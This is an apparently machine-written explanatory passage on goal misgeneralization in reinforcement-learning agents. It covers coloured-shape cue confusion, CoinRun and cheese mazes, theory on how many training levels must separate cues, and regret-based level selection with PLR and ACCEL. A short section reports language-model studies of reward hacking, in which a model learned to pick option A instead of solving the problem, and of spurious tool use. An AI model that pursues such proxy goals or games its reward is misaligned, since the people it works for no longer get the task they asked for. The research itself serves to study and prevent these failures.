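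The entries off the diagonal show what Brown and Young call feature confusion, where training on one cue changes the value of another. Training on diamonds raises the value of filled circles, which no agent had trained on, but has practically no effect on hollow diamonds, which gain value from training on rings instead. The networks may therefore respond more to whether an object is solid or an outline than to its geometry. As in the yellow-line maze, the network may not be using the cue that a person would call "shape".

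To measure the model's errors, Brown and Young used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones. They compared the model with several alternatives:

| Model | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Both stages at once, order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
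| No confusion between cues | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full model correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 87.7% of pairs, excluding near-ties. When the researchers measured only relative preference, leaving out episodes that ended with neither object, the figure was 79.0%.

The second column is the harder test because the model was fitted without any agents trained in two stages. Its predictions were still far more accurate than equal probabilities. A version fitted only to agents trained without distractors predicted the choices of agents trained with them with an error of 0.154.

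In the same comparison, ignoring the first stage increases the error considerably, so what an agent trained on earlier clearly matters. Ignoring only the order of the stages hardly increases the error, and for most of these agents a list of past goals predicts behaviour almost as well as an ordered history. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but explains a fairly small part of the differences between agents, and that their model may not yet capture this effect properly.

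Assuming that the values of colour and shape add up introduces some error. When Brown and Young fitted a separate value for every colour and shape to each agent's own choices, the error was 0.125, compared with 0.092 when they fitted a separate value for every object. The difference reflects preferences that no sum of colour and shape values can express, such as an interest in red crosses but not in red things or crosses generally. They also tried a version with combinations of cues, which had an error of 0.161. They left feature confusion out of that version to limit the number of constants, but it did better than the additive model without confusion, so combinations probably matter.

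The evidence comes from one small network, one algorithm (PPO) and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Each training pipeline was run with only one seed. Averaging over many pipelines reduces the influence of any one unusual run, but it doesn't show how much agents with the same training history would differ. In the yellow-line maze, such agents sometimes differed completely.

### Related tests on language models

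As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the coloured-shape tests on larger agents or language models, or to have fitted the latent policy gradient model to them. Several studies from 2026 test related effects.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used the most similar setting, in which a language model moved through grid mazes. In one maze with two paths, the model favoured the path with a useless key and picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That would be an effect of training history, but the experiment didn't control what the model had trained on.

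In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train ten language models on multiple-choice maths questions in which option A was always correct, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. They then shuffled the options. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got only 26% of answers right, compared with 67% after training on shuffled options. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose A 94% of the time.

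Some models lost the habit after 200 more training steps on shuffled questions, but two of the three runs of the small Qwen2.5 model still chose A for about 84% of 50 questions on other subjects. This is a stronger kind of persistence than in the coloured-shape mazes, because the shuffled questions penalised the habit about three quarters of the time. However, the penalty applied only to maths questions, and 50 questions are a small sample.

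A cue's strength may also depend on what the model had already learned to associate with it. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer factual questions with a web search tool and maths questions with a Python interpreter. They added an irrelevant tag to all the factual questions. When they later added the tag to maths questions, searches rose by up to 39.2 percentage points if it resembled a web index entry, but by at most 3.5 points if it resembled computer code. In the terms of the maze model, the search-like tags had a higher saliency, presumably because of the language model's earlier training. The language model formed no comparable habit with the Python tool, which it had not learned to use well.

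Whether an old preference survives also depends on the training method, which Brown and Young did not vary. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave copies of a language model different political leanings by training them on survey answers, then trained them again on new mixtures of answers. In this second stage, supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, removed the old leaning, however strong, when the mixture was roughly balanced. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left the leaning close to what it had been when the mixture was balanced. With this method, removing an extreme leaning took a clear majority of answers from the opposing side.

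## How many training levels must separate the cues

In CoinRun, agents ran past far fewer coins when 2% of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. Whether 2% is small depends on how much reward an agent gives up by ignoring the coin and how many of these levels it plays during training.

Consider an agent that always pursues the correlated cue. It earns the full return in levels that don't separate the cues. In levels from the separating generator, it falls short of the best return by an average of $L$. Its average shortfall over all training levels is therefore

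$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha L=\alpha L.$$

$L$ is convenient to express as a fraction of the best return. If the agent hits the rewarded object by accident in a fraction $b$ of these levels and misses it in the rest, $L$ is about $1-b$.

The crude right-moving policy that Armstrong and colleagues wrote for CoinRun collected 55.5% of randomly placed coins, so $L$ is about 0.45. With $\alpha$ at 2%, an agent that ignores the coin loses about 0.9% of the maximum return. This figure is probably too high, because even an agent that looks for coins would die before reaching some of them.

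An agent that never looks for a coin can therefore earn about 99% of the maximum reward. If it also dies in 5% of levels, learning to survive would raise its reward much more than learning to look for coins.

### Small shares and large numbers

A small share of a long training run can still be many episodes. Langosco and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million steps, and a CoinRun level lasts at most 1,000 steps. Each run therefore contained at least 200,000 episodes, and when $\alpha$ was 2%, about 4,000 of them had a randomly placed coin.

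The true number is probably much higher, because most levels take far fewer than 1,000 steps. At 100 steps per episode, the agent would have played 2 million episodes. The coin would have been randomly placed in 40,000 of those, and an agent that always ran right would have missed it in about 18,000. The training set had 100,000 levels, only about 2,000 of them with a randomly placed coin, so the agent would have played each level about 20 times.

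Each update averages over a batch of episodes, so the share of levels that separate the cues determines how strongly a typical update favours the coin. The number of such levels the agent sees also depends on how long training lasts, and even a small effect can add up over many updates.

### Why a near-optimal agent can pursue the wrong cue

Training rarely finds the best possible policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the margin by which the trained policy may fall short of the best average return in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, at least one policy within this margin pursues the correlated cue.

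Their theorem scales returns to lie between 0 and 1. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels are $C$-distinguishing, so some policy that is optimal for the correlated cue loses more than $C$ there, and the rest are non-distinguishing. In the new situations, the share of $C$-distinguishing levels is $\beta$, which is larger than $\alpha$. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy satisfies all three of these conditions:

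- its average return in training is within $\varepsilon$ of the best
- it is optimal for the correlated cue in the new situations
- its average return there is more than $\beta C$ below the best for the rewarded object

The proof constructs this policy level by level. In each $C$-distinguishing level, the policy follows behaviour that is optimal for the correlated cue but loses more than $C$. The definition guarantees that such behaviour exists. In every other level, the policy follows any behaviour that is optimal for the correlated cue. One policy can combine these behaviours because the theorem assumes that it can observe which level it is in.

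In training, this policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, because anything optimal for the correlated cue in those levels is also optimal for the rewarded object. It loses at most 1 in each $C$-distinguishing level, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the margin $\varepsilon$. In the new situations, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of levels, so it loses more than $\beta C$ on average.

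For example, suppose $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01, $C$ is 0.5, and every new level is $C$-distinguishing. Then the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.5 in the new levels.

The proof assumes the worst case, that the policy loses everything in a separating level. If it loses only $L$ on average, the same argument works whenever $\alpha L\le\varepsilon$. In CoinRun with $\alpha$ at 2%, a margin of 0.9% would therefore be enough for a policy that ignores coins to count as near-optimal.

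The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. A policy that always pursues the rewarded object is optimal, and therefore also within the margin, at every value of $\alpha$. Inductive bias determines which of the two policies an agent learns, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left it out of their analysis.

Nor does an $\alpha$ above $\varepsilon$ guarantee that the agent learns the right goal. An agent might pursue the correlated cue in only a share $q$ of the separating levels, at a cost of $\alpha qL$. This stays within the margin as long as

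$$q\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha L}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, $\alpha$ at 10% and $L$ at 1, a near-optimal agent could still pursue the wrong cue in a tenth of the separating levels. As $\alpha$ rises, the margin allows this failure in a smaller share of those levels, so there is no reason to expect all the failures to disappear at a particular value of $\alpha$.

### Cheese in a corner and cheese on a dish

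To find out how large the share has to be in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in new versions of the mazes that Langosco and colleagues had used. In the corner maze, the correlated cue is the top left corner. The grid is 13 by 13 squares, and each square independently has a 25% chance of being a wall. The mouse starts on a random free square. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, which earns it 1 point, or after 128 steps. The ordinary generator always puts the cheese in the corner, and the separating generator puts it on a random free square.

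These mazes have loops and open areas, unlike the Procgen mazes, so the mouse can usually walk around something it isn't heading for. Walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of the ordinary levels and 7% of those with randomly placed cheese, because a corner is easier to block than an interior square. The mouse learns nothing about either cue from an unsolvable level, so the effective share of separating levels is slightly below $\alpha$.

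In the dish maze, the correlated cue is an object, a dish. The ordinary generator puts the cheese and the dish together on a random square, while the separating generator places each independently. Only the cheese earns a reward, but touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that reaches the dish first can't go on to get the cheese.

The mouse receives grids of zeros and ones instead of a colour picture. One grid marks the walls, another the mouse and another the cheese, so no object can disappear the way the yellow line did when the image shrank. Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in six identical grids to encourage the network to rely on it, because the cheese and the dish would otherwise be interchangeable in ordinary levels.

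They varied $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1 and added runs at 0 and 1 for comparison. The usual training method, called domain randomization, draws levels at random from the mixture. Every training cycle used 256 new levels and 128 steps in each, or 32,768 steps in total. A run of 200 million steps therefore contained about 1.56 million levels, and these are the expected numbers from the separating generator:

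| Separating fraction $\alpha$ | Levels in the whole run | Levels in an average batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 156,000 | 26 |
| 1% | 15,600 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,560 | 0.26 |
| 0.01% | 156 | 0.026 |
| 0.001% | 16 | 0.0026 |

At 0.1%, about three batches in four contain no separating level at all. At 0.001%, the mouse meets one about every 390 batches.

### The share that each maze required

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the trained mice on 256 levels from the separating generator. Mice trained with domain randomization followed the wrong cue until this generator supplied about 10% of their training levels in the corner maze and about 1% in the dish maze.

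The researchers also found a threshold of about 10% in a third environment, a version of the maze with keys and chests. Its ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and its separating levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Training in this environment lasted 400 million steps.

In the corner and dish mazes, the mice did well in ordinary levels at every value of $\alpha$, so a low test score did not come from a general loss of skill. When they earned little for the cheese in the test levels, they would have scored highly if the reward had been for reaching the corner or the dish.

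An average return doesn't show whether a mouse sometimes ignores the cheese wherever it is or always ignores it in certain positions. For the corner maze, the researchers created 122 levels with the same walls and starting square but the cheese in a different position in each. As $\alpha$ rose, the mice generally collected the cheese from a larger share of positions, though some training methods left individual positions where the mouse still did badly. This fits the idea that a near-optimal agent can keep pursuing the wrong cue in a shrinking share of levels, but the test used only one seed per training setting and one layout of walls.

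They also tried a separating generator that placed the cheese only within a small region around the corner, then tested the mice with cheese anywhere in the maze. With domain randomization, the mice's return was low for every region size. In the earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, mice found distant cheese more often as a similar region grew, but every training level in that experiment placed the cheese at random within the region. Using such levels for only part of training was much less effective, although the newer maze also differed in other ways.

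### More copies of the dish

To test whether how easy a cue is affects the share of training levels that must separate the two cues, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of copies of the dish, originally six, and left the rest of the maze unchanged. With a single copy, mice trained with domain randomization somewhat resisted pursuing the dish, even at small values of $\alpha$. Extra copies made them much more likely to pursue it.

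A simple linear network shows why copies could have this effect. Suppose its response to a square is the sum of the inputs there, each multiplied by its own weight. When the cheese and the dish coincide, all seven inputs are 1, so each update changes all seven weights equally. The dish has six weights and the cheese has one, so the network's response to the dish grows six times as fast. If all the weights started at zero, the dish would account for six sevenths of the total response.

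In the model Brown and Young fitted to their coloured-shape agents, a cue with higher saliency gains value faster in the same way. The mouse's network is nonlinear and has many layers, so the six-to-one ratio is only an illustration.

### Longer training

A longer run gives the agent more separating levels without changing their share of the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomization in the dish maze from 200 million to 1,500 million steps, using three seeds. With $\alpha$ at 0.1%, the mice gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. At lower values, further training helped less and less, and even 1,500 million steps were not enough to stop the pursuit.

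The researchers see this as consistent with their theorem, because longer training should bring the policy closer to the best return and so reduce $\varepsilon$. The results also fit a simpler account in which the mouse needs a certain number of separating levels:

| Separating fraction $\alpha$ | Training steps | Separating levels | Did the mice learn to seek the cheese? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | 15,600 | Yes |
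| 0.1% | 200 million | 1,560 | Not reliably |
| 0.1% | 1,500 million | 11,700 | Yes |
| 0.01% | 1,500 million | 1,170 | Not reliably |

In both successful cases the mice had played more than 10,000 separating levels, and in both unsuccessful cases fewer than 2,000. If success depends on this number, a mouse trained with $\alpha$ at 0.01% should succeed after about 20 billion steps, when it would have played the same 15,600 levels. But it might still fail, for example if the occasional updates towards the cheese are too weak to change behaviour reinforced in millions of ordinary levels. No one has run training for that long in this maze.

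The number needed clearly differs between environments. In the corner maze, 15,600 separating levels at $\alpha=1\%$ were not enough for mice to learn to seek the cheese. Mice that learned this at 10% had played about 156,000 such levels by the end of training. Matching this number at 1% would take 2 billion steps, but the researchers extended training only in the dish maze.

### A predicted number of episodes

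Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a theoretical reason to expect the number of separating episodes to matter. They studied an idealised learner that weighs regret against complexity, measured by the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC describes how fast the volume of nearly equally good parameters shrinks around a solution. A low LLC means that many nearby settings of the network work almost as well. The LLC makes precise the earlier guess about CoinRun that simple goals win because they leave more parameters free to vary.

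After $n$ episodes, the learner favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

$$nG+\lambda\log n,$$

where $G$ is the policy's average regret and $\lambda$ is its LLC. The regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple policy with some regret can win at first and a more complex policy with less regret can win later. The change comes at a critical number of episodes $n^*$, given by

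$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

Here $\delta\lambda$ is how much more complex the better policy is, and $\delta G$ is how much less regret it has.

For a mouse that goes to the corner, compared with one that always goes to the cheese, $\delta G$ is the cost $\alpha L$. Substituting this and multiplying by $\alpha$ gives the critical number of episodes from the separating generator:

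$$\alpha n^*=\frac{\delta\lambda}{L}\log n^*.$$

The share $\alpha$ now affects the right-hand side only through a logarithm, provided that $\delta\lambda$ and $L$ stay the same. With invented values of $\delta\lambda=10$ and $L=0.5$, the formula gives these numbers:

| Separating fraction $\alpha$ | All episodes needed | Separating episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,460 | 146 |
| 1% | 19,800 | 198 |
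| 0.1% | 248,000 | 248 |

As $\alpha$ falls, the total number of episodes rises steeply, while the number of separating episodes rises slowly. If the cues are perfectly correlated, $\delta G$ is zero and the learner never leaves the simpler policy. The formula also implies that the learner needs more separating episodes when ignoring the rewarded object loses less reward, or when the policy that pursues the object is much more complex.

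Elliott and colleagues tested the general idea in a simplified corner maze, an 11 by 11 grid with no inner walls. They used the same mixture of levels and nearly the same network as Abdel Sadek and colleagues, but a simpler policy gradient algorithm without a critic. In one run, with $\alpha$ at about two thirds, the mouse learned in three stages. It first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then still moved up and left, but passed through the cheese when possible. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose, as the theory predicts.

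In the middle stage, a partial solution reduces the incentive to learn the full one. A mouse that moves only up and left can still collect cheese that lies in those directions. That covers 4,235 of the 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese in the empty grid, or 29%, so $L$ falls to about 0.71. With $\alpha$ at two thirds, the mouse still loses nearly half of the best return by ignoring the rest of the cheese. If $\alpha$ were 1%, it would lose only about 0.7%.

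The discount factor also matters. Elliott and colleagues note that a lower one gives the mouse more reason to stop wandering up and left at random, because a roundabout route then reduces the discounted reward more. With the factor of 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, a detour reduces it very little.

The formula can't yet predict a threshold for an actual agent. Elliott and colleagues say it is still an open problem how their idealised learner relates to ordinary gradient-based training. The gap in complexity may also change during training. In every run, the LLC estimate gradually fell during the final stage, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

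### Why 2%, 1% and 10% are not one constant

The table compares the results using the cost formula. For the mazes, the cost depends on a rough estimate of how often a mouse would find the cheese by accident. A maze has about 127 free squares, and a typical route crosses about 12 of them to reach the corner or about 9 to reach the dish. The mouse would therefore find the cheese by accident only about 10% of the time in the corner maze and 7% in the dish maze. The cost estimates leave out unsolvable levels.

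| Environment | Separating fraction | Separating levels or episodes in training | Cost of ignoring the rewarded object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 2% | at least 4,000 episodes | about 0.9% |
| Dish maze | about 1% | 15,600 levels | about 0.9% |
| Corner maze | about 10% | 156,000 levels | about 9% |
| Keys and chests | about 10% | 312,000 levels | not estimated |

The overall losses in CoinRun and the dish maze are almost equal, because the agent loses about half as much on a level with a misplaced coin as on one with a misplaced piece of cheese. This may be a coincidence, since the 2% in CoinRun is the smallest share of levels that Langosco and colleagues tried, not a measured threshold. The loss per level also can't explain why the corner maze needs ten times the share of levels that the dish maze does, since a mouse that ignores the cheese loses nearly all the reward in both. No experiment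 has varied the loss per level on its own.

The episode continues after the mouse reaches the corner but ends when it reaches the dish, which may be relevant. A mouse could visit the corner and then fetch the cheese, taking only a few extra steps. Training would do little to remove this detour because the mouse would still earn almost the full return. For the same reason, the detour can't explain the low scores at 1%.

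How easy each cue is to learn affects the threshold. The experiment with copies of the dish is direct evidence for this, but only within that maze. A corner may be easier to learn than a dish because it never moves, so the mouse can head for it without looking at any object. In the dish maze, both cues move from level to level, so the mouse has to learn to find an object whichever cue it follows. Switching from the dish to the cheese may therefore require only a small change to the network. To test this explanation, researchers would need to compare a fixed and a moving cue in otherwise identical mazes.

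Longer runs in the dish maze showed that the length of training also matters. But it doesn't explain the difference between the corner and the dish, because the main runs in both mazes lasted 200 million steps. The CoinRun agents trained for just as long, but with a learning rate ten times as high and a stronger bonus for random actions. A higher learning rate makes each update larger, and random actions give an agent more chances to discover that the rewarded object is worth seeking. Either could lower the share of levels that must separate the cues, but neither study tested this.

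The studies also used different criteria for success. Langosco and colleagues called the result at 2% a great improvement, although failures had fallen by only about two-thirds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that 2% "prevents" goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, a stronger claim than Langosco and colleagues made. In their own mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for the share at which the average return stopped being low. Their threshold in the corner maze might have been below 10% if they had required only a two-thirds reduction in failures. If Langosco and colleagues had required an agent that almost never ignores a coin, the share for CoinRun would have been above 2%.

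## Choosing training levels by regret when separating levels are rare

When few levels separate the cues, a mouse that trains on randomly drawn levels spends nearly all its time in ordinary ones. To train on the rare levels more often without having to identify them, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret. A mouse that always heads for the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there, but high regret when the cheese is somewhere else within reach. If a procedure replays the levels with the highest regret, separating levels should make up a growing share of training until the mouse goes to the cheese.

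In unsupervised environment design, an algorithm chooses the training levels. Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed a regret-based version in 2020 to make agents learn faster and cope better with new levels. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret suits this purpose because it is highest in levels that are hard but solvable. An agent has little regret in a level it finds easy and none in an impossible one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether the same method also changes which cue an agent follows.

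### A guarantee that does not depend on the separating fraction

Ordinary training aims for the highest average return over a fixed mixture of levels. The alternative objective, minimax expected regret, judges each policy by the mixture that is worst for it. Let $\Lambda$ be any distribution over the available levels and $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ the average regret of policy $\pi$ under it. The objective is

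$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, then under any new distribution $\Lambda'$ over the same levels, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda')\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda')-\varepsilon.$$

To prove this result, their Theorem 2, they assume that a policy can observe which level it is in, so one policy can act optimally in every level and have no regret. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under its worst distribution. Its average regret under $\Lambda'$ can't be higher, because the maximum is taken over a set of distributions that includes $\Lambda'$.

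The result holds for any correlated cue, no matter how rarely ordinary training separates it from the rewarded object. Because the worst distribution may consist of a single level, the policy can't lose more than $\varepsilon$ in any level. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, since a near-optimal policy can still pursue the wrong cue in some separating levels.

Conversely, a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret. If the search for the worst distribution falls short of the maximum regret by up to $\eta$, the guarantee still holds, but the policy's possible loss rises from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

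The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything. If two levels look identical but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, no policy can be optimal in both, so some regret is unavoidable. The objective then doesn't reward reducing regret in other levels below this floor. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how learning stagnates at this point, because the procedure keeps choosing levels where regret can't fall any further, and proposes a refined objective to address this. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) raises a related problem. The best choice of door depends on how often the cheese is behind each, and a procedure that selects levels changes those frequencies.

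How reassuring the guarantee is also depends on what a loss of $\varepsilon$ means in practice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects that theoretical results stated relative to the best possible performance can't distinguish a slightly worse outcome from a harmful one. It suggests comparing an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. The distinction is unimportant in a cheese maze, where the worst outcome is that the mouse doesn't get the cheese.

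Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on the levels where the agent earns the least, and it failed badly. Unsolvable levels give the lowest return, and in the corner maze they came to fill about 80% of the store of training levels for most values of $\alpha$, compared with 18% of the levels from the ordinary generator. The mice did not even learn to reach cheese in the corner.

### Replaying and editing levels

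No one can search every distribution over mazes, so practical methods store promising levels in a buffer that they keep updating. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such methods, each with a buffer of 4,096 levels.

The first is prioritized level replay (PLR), which alternates between two kinds of cycle. In one, the current policy plays 256 new levels from the usual mixture, and PLR estimates the policy's regret in each. The levels with the highest estimates replace those with the lowest in the buffer. In the other, the policy trains on levels from the buffer, mostly ones with high estimated regret. Some of the sampling weight goes to levels the policy hasn't played for a while, so that their estimates don't become too outdated. The original PLR also trained the agent on new levels, while a later "robust" version trains it only on replayed ones (*Beyond Fixed Tasks*, 2025). Abdel Sadek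 and colleagues used the robust version, with about two cycles of new levels for every cycle of replay.

The second method, ACCEL, adds a third step. After each replay cycle, it makes 12 small random changes to the levels just played and estimates the regret of the resulting levels. In the main experiments, these changes could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but they never moved the cheese. They could therefore turn one separating level into many others with the cheese in the same place, but could never turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

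Neither method can pick out separating levels at the start of training, because a mouse that can't yet navigate has high regret in every solvable level. Its regret in ordinary levels falls only after it has learned to reach the corner, and the separating levels then rank highest.

Scoring levels takes extra play. All methods had the same number of training steps, but a run in the corner or dish maze took about 80 minutes with replay and 40 minutes with random sampling. With two cycles of new levels for every replay cycle, PLR would score about 3.1 million new levels in a run of 200 million training steps, twice as many as an ordinary run contains.

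### Two ways to estimate regret

To calculate regret, one has to know the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. The researchers used two estimates of it.

The first estimate of regret is the highest return the agent has earned in the level minus the average return of the current policy. It requires no knowledge of the game. The second replaces the highest return seen so far with the true maximum, which a program computes from the map. This is easy in the cheese mazes, where the best return is $\gamma^{d-1}$ if the shortest route to the cheese takes $d$ steps, or zero if walls cut off the cheese. Few real tasks have such a solver, so the exact version mainly shows what the methods could do with better estimates.

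The table gives both estimates for a mouse that always goes to the corner, in four invented levels with a discount factor of 0.999.

| Level | Best possible return | Best return seen | Current return | Exact regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 15 steps away | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, 15 steps away, never found | 0.986 | 0 | 0 | 0.986 | 0 |
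| The same, found once by accident after 60 steps | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0 | 0.986 | 0.943 |
| Cheese behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate from experience is weakest in the case shown in the second row. Until the mouse has reached the cheese at least once, the level looks the same as an unsolvable one, and the procedure is likely to discard it. In a small maze, the mouse reaches the cheese by chance often enough that this doesn't matter much. One success is enough because the procedure keeps the best return.

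### How rare the separating levels could be

Both methods trained on separating levels more often than random sampling would have, with one exception in the maze of keys and chests. In the corner maze, mice trained on random levels needed a separating fraction of about 10%, but every combination of method and estimate succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower values. If a mouse needs the same share of separating levels in training however the levels are chosen, the methods must have raised that share roughly tenfold.

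The regret-based methods did not always raise the share of separating levels to the same value. The mice trained on fewer separating levels when $\alpha$ was smaller, whereas the theorem assumes an ideal search that finds the worst levels wherever they are. PLR can replay a level only after the generator has produced it. PLR was generally the least robust when it estimated regret from experience.

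ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three environments at every positive $\alpha$ tested, down to 0.001%. At this value, ACCEL would come across only about 16 separating levels in a run in the corner or dish maze, no more than an ordinary run contains. The mouse plays each of these levels once in an ordinary run, but ACCEL keeps them and makes copies.

These edits never move the cheese, so the copies in the corner maze could have had cheese in only about 16 of the roughly 127 free squares. The mice still did well in test levels with cheese anywhere. A mouse apparently doesn't have to practise with cheese in every position, as long as it often practises with cheese in some positions away from the corner. The experiment with cheese only in a small region around the corner partly supports this, because regret-based methods, unlike random sampling, sometimes taught the mouse there to find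 distant cheese.

The extra computing time is unlikely to explain the advantage, at least in the dish maze. At the lower values of $\alpha$, even the longest random sampling runs there (1,500 million steps) did worse than most regret-based methods did within 200 million steps.

Regret-based methods were also less sensitive to how conspicuous the correlated cue was. Adding copies of the dish strongly affected ordinary training, but it hardly changed how often the regret-based methods chose separating levels, and the mice they trained did about as well as before. A mouse that pursues the dish misses the cheese whether the level has one dish or six, so its regret is the same.

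### Edits that move the cheese

If no level in the mixture separates the cues, replay cannot select one that does. Neither PLR nor the standard version of ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization at $\alpha=0$.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried other rules for editing. An "unrestricted" version made 11 edits of the usual kind and then put the cheese on a random square. With either estimate of regret, it filled the buffer with separating levels even when the original mixture contained none ($\alpha=0$). This is not very surprising, because moving the cheese to a random square nearly always separates it from the corner, so most of the edited levels were separating ones. The researchers treated this version as a baseline that should perform about as well as training with $\alpha=1$. It shows that separating levels can come from the editor as well as the generator, but somebody still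 has to write an editor that moves the cheese.

In another version, the editor's last change put the cheese on a random square with probability $\alpha$ and in the corner otherwise. Unlike the standard editor, this one could create new separating levels. But it also destroyed nearly all the separating levels it copied, because at $\alpha=1\%$ it put the cheese back in the corner 99 times out of 100. It performed worse than the standard version. A mixture of the two rules, which left the cheese alone in about 35% of cases, performed between the two. When separating levels are rare, preserving the ones already found apparently matters more than occasionally making a new one.

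### Keys and chests

The method failed in the maze of keys and chests, where opening a chest earns 1 point and uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so the mouse can open at most 3 chests in either kind of level. It has 128 steps to do so.

The keys are the cue that correlates with reward, but only approximately. In an ordinary level the mouse needs every key, so a mouse that likes collecting keys usually does well, though it may lose a little by fetching another key when it could have opened a nearby chest first. In a separating level, seven of the ten keys are useless. Collecting them all wastes time, but with a discount factor of 0.999, opening a chest 50 steps late reduces its value by only about 5%. The mouse loses much more if time runs out before it has opened all three chests.

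ACCEL did worse here than random sampling when it used the estimate from experience. Neither method raised the share of separating levels as it had in the other mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the estimate. The maze has only three chests, so the mouse is unlikely to earn a high return by chance, and the best return seen stays well below the best possible.

Suppose a mouse usually opens one chest in a separating level and has never opened more. Its estimated regret there is about 0, though it could have earned almost 2 points more. In an ordinary level, where chests are everywhere, the mouse may once have opened all three and now opens two on average, so its estimated regret is about 1. The procedure then ranks the ordinary level higher, although the mouse has more to learn from the separating level.

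ACCEL makes such a mistake worse by producing more levels like the one it wrongly selected. Copying levels helped ACCEL a lot in the cheese mazes, but here it was a handicap, and the mistake affected ACCEL even more than PLR.

ACCEL also worked in this environment when it used exact regret, so the failure came from the regret estimate, not from replaying or editing levels. But the exact solver took some effort to build. It compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests, using the shortest distances between them. This is feasible in a 13 by 13 maze with at most ten objects of each kind, but wouldn't be in most environments people care about.

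### Newer ways to score levels

The weakness of such estimates is well known outside research on goal misgeneralization. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2025) write that the usual approximations fail to identify challenging levels. Researchers suggested several replacements in 2026.

One of them is learnability. If an agent succeeds in a level with probability $p$, its learnability is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts this score, citing earlier evidence that two common regret estimates correlate poorly with it. *Frontier Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that learn to solve reasoning problems. If the model solves a problem in $s$ of $n$ attempts, the regret is $1-s/n$ when $s>0$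 and zero when $s=0$. For example, two successes in eight attempts give a regret of 0.75.

Both scores make sense for teaching a skill, since an agent learns little from a problem it can't yet solve. But they could work poorly for correcting a wrong goal. An agent that always follows the correlated cue may have all the skill it needs and still never succeed in a separating level, and training with either score would then discard the level as too hard.

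The critic's prediction error might be a better signal. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate of future reward stayed high at the end wall even when there was no coin beside it. If a mouse's critic likewise predicts a reward in the corner, the reward at an empty corner will fall far short of the prediction, whether or not the mouse has ever found the cheese. *PACE* (2026) scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters, and a large prediction error could well produce a large change. No one seems to have tested such a score on levels that separate two cues.

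Abdel Sadek and colleagues also suggest training a second agent to estimate the best return. This would help only if the second agent goes to the cheese when the first does not. Two agents with the same inductive bias might both go to the corner, in which case comparing their returns would show no regret.

### When nobody knows the correlated cue

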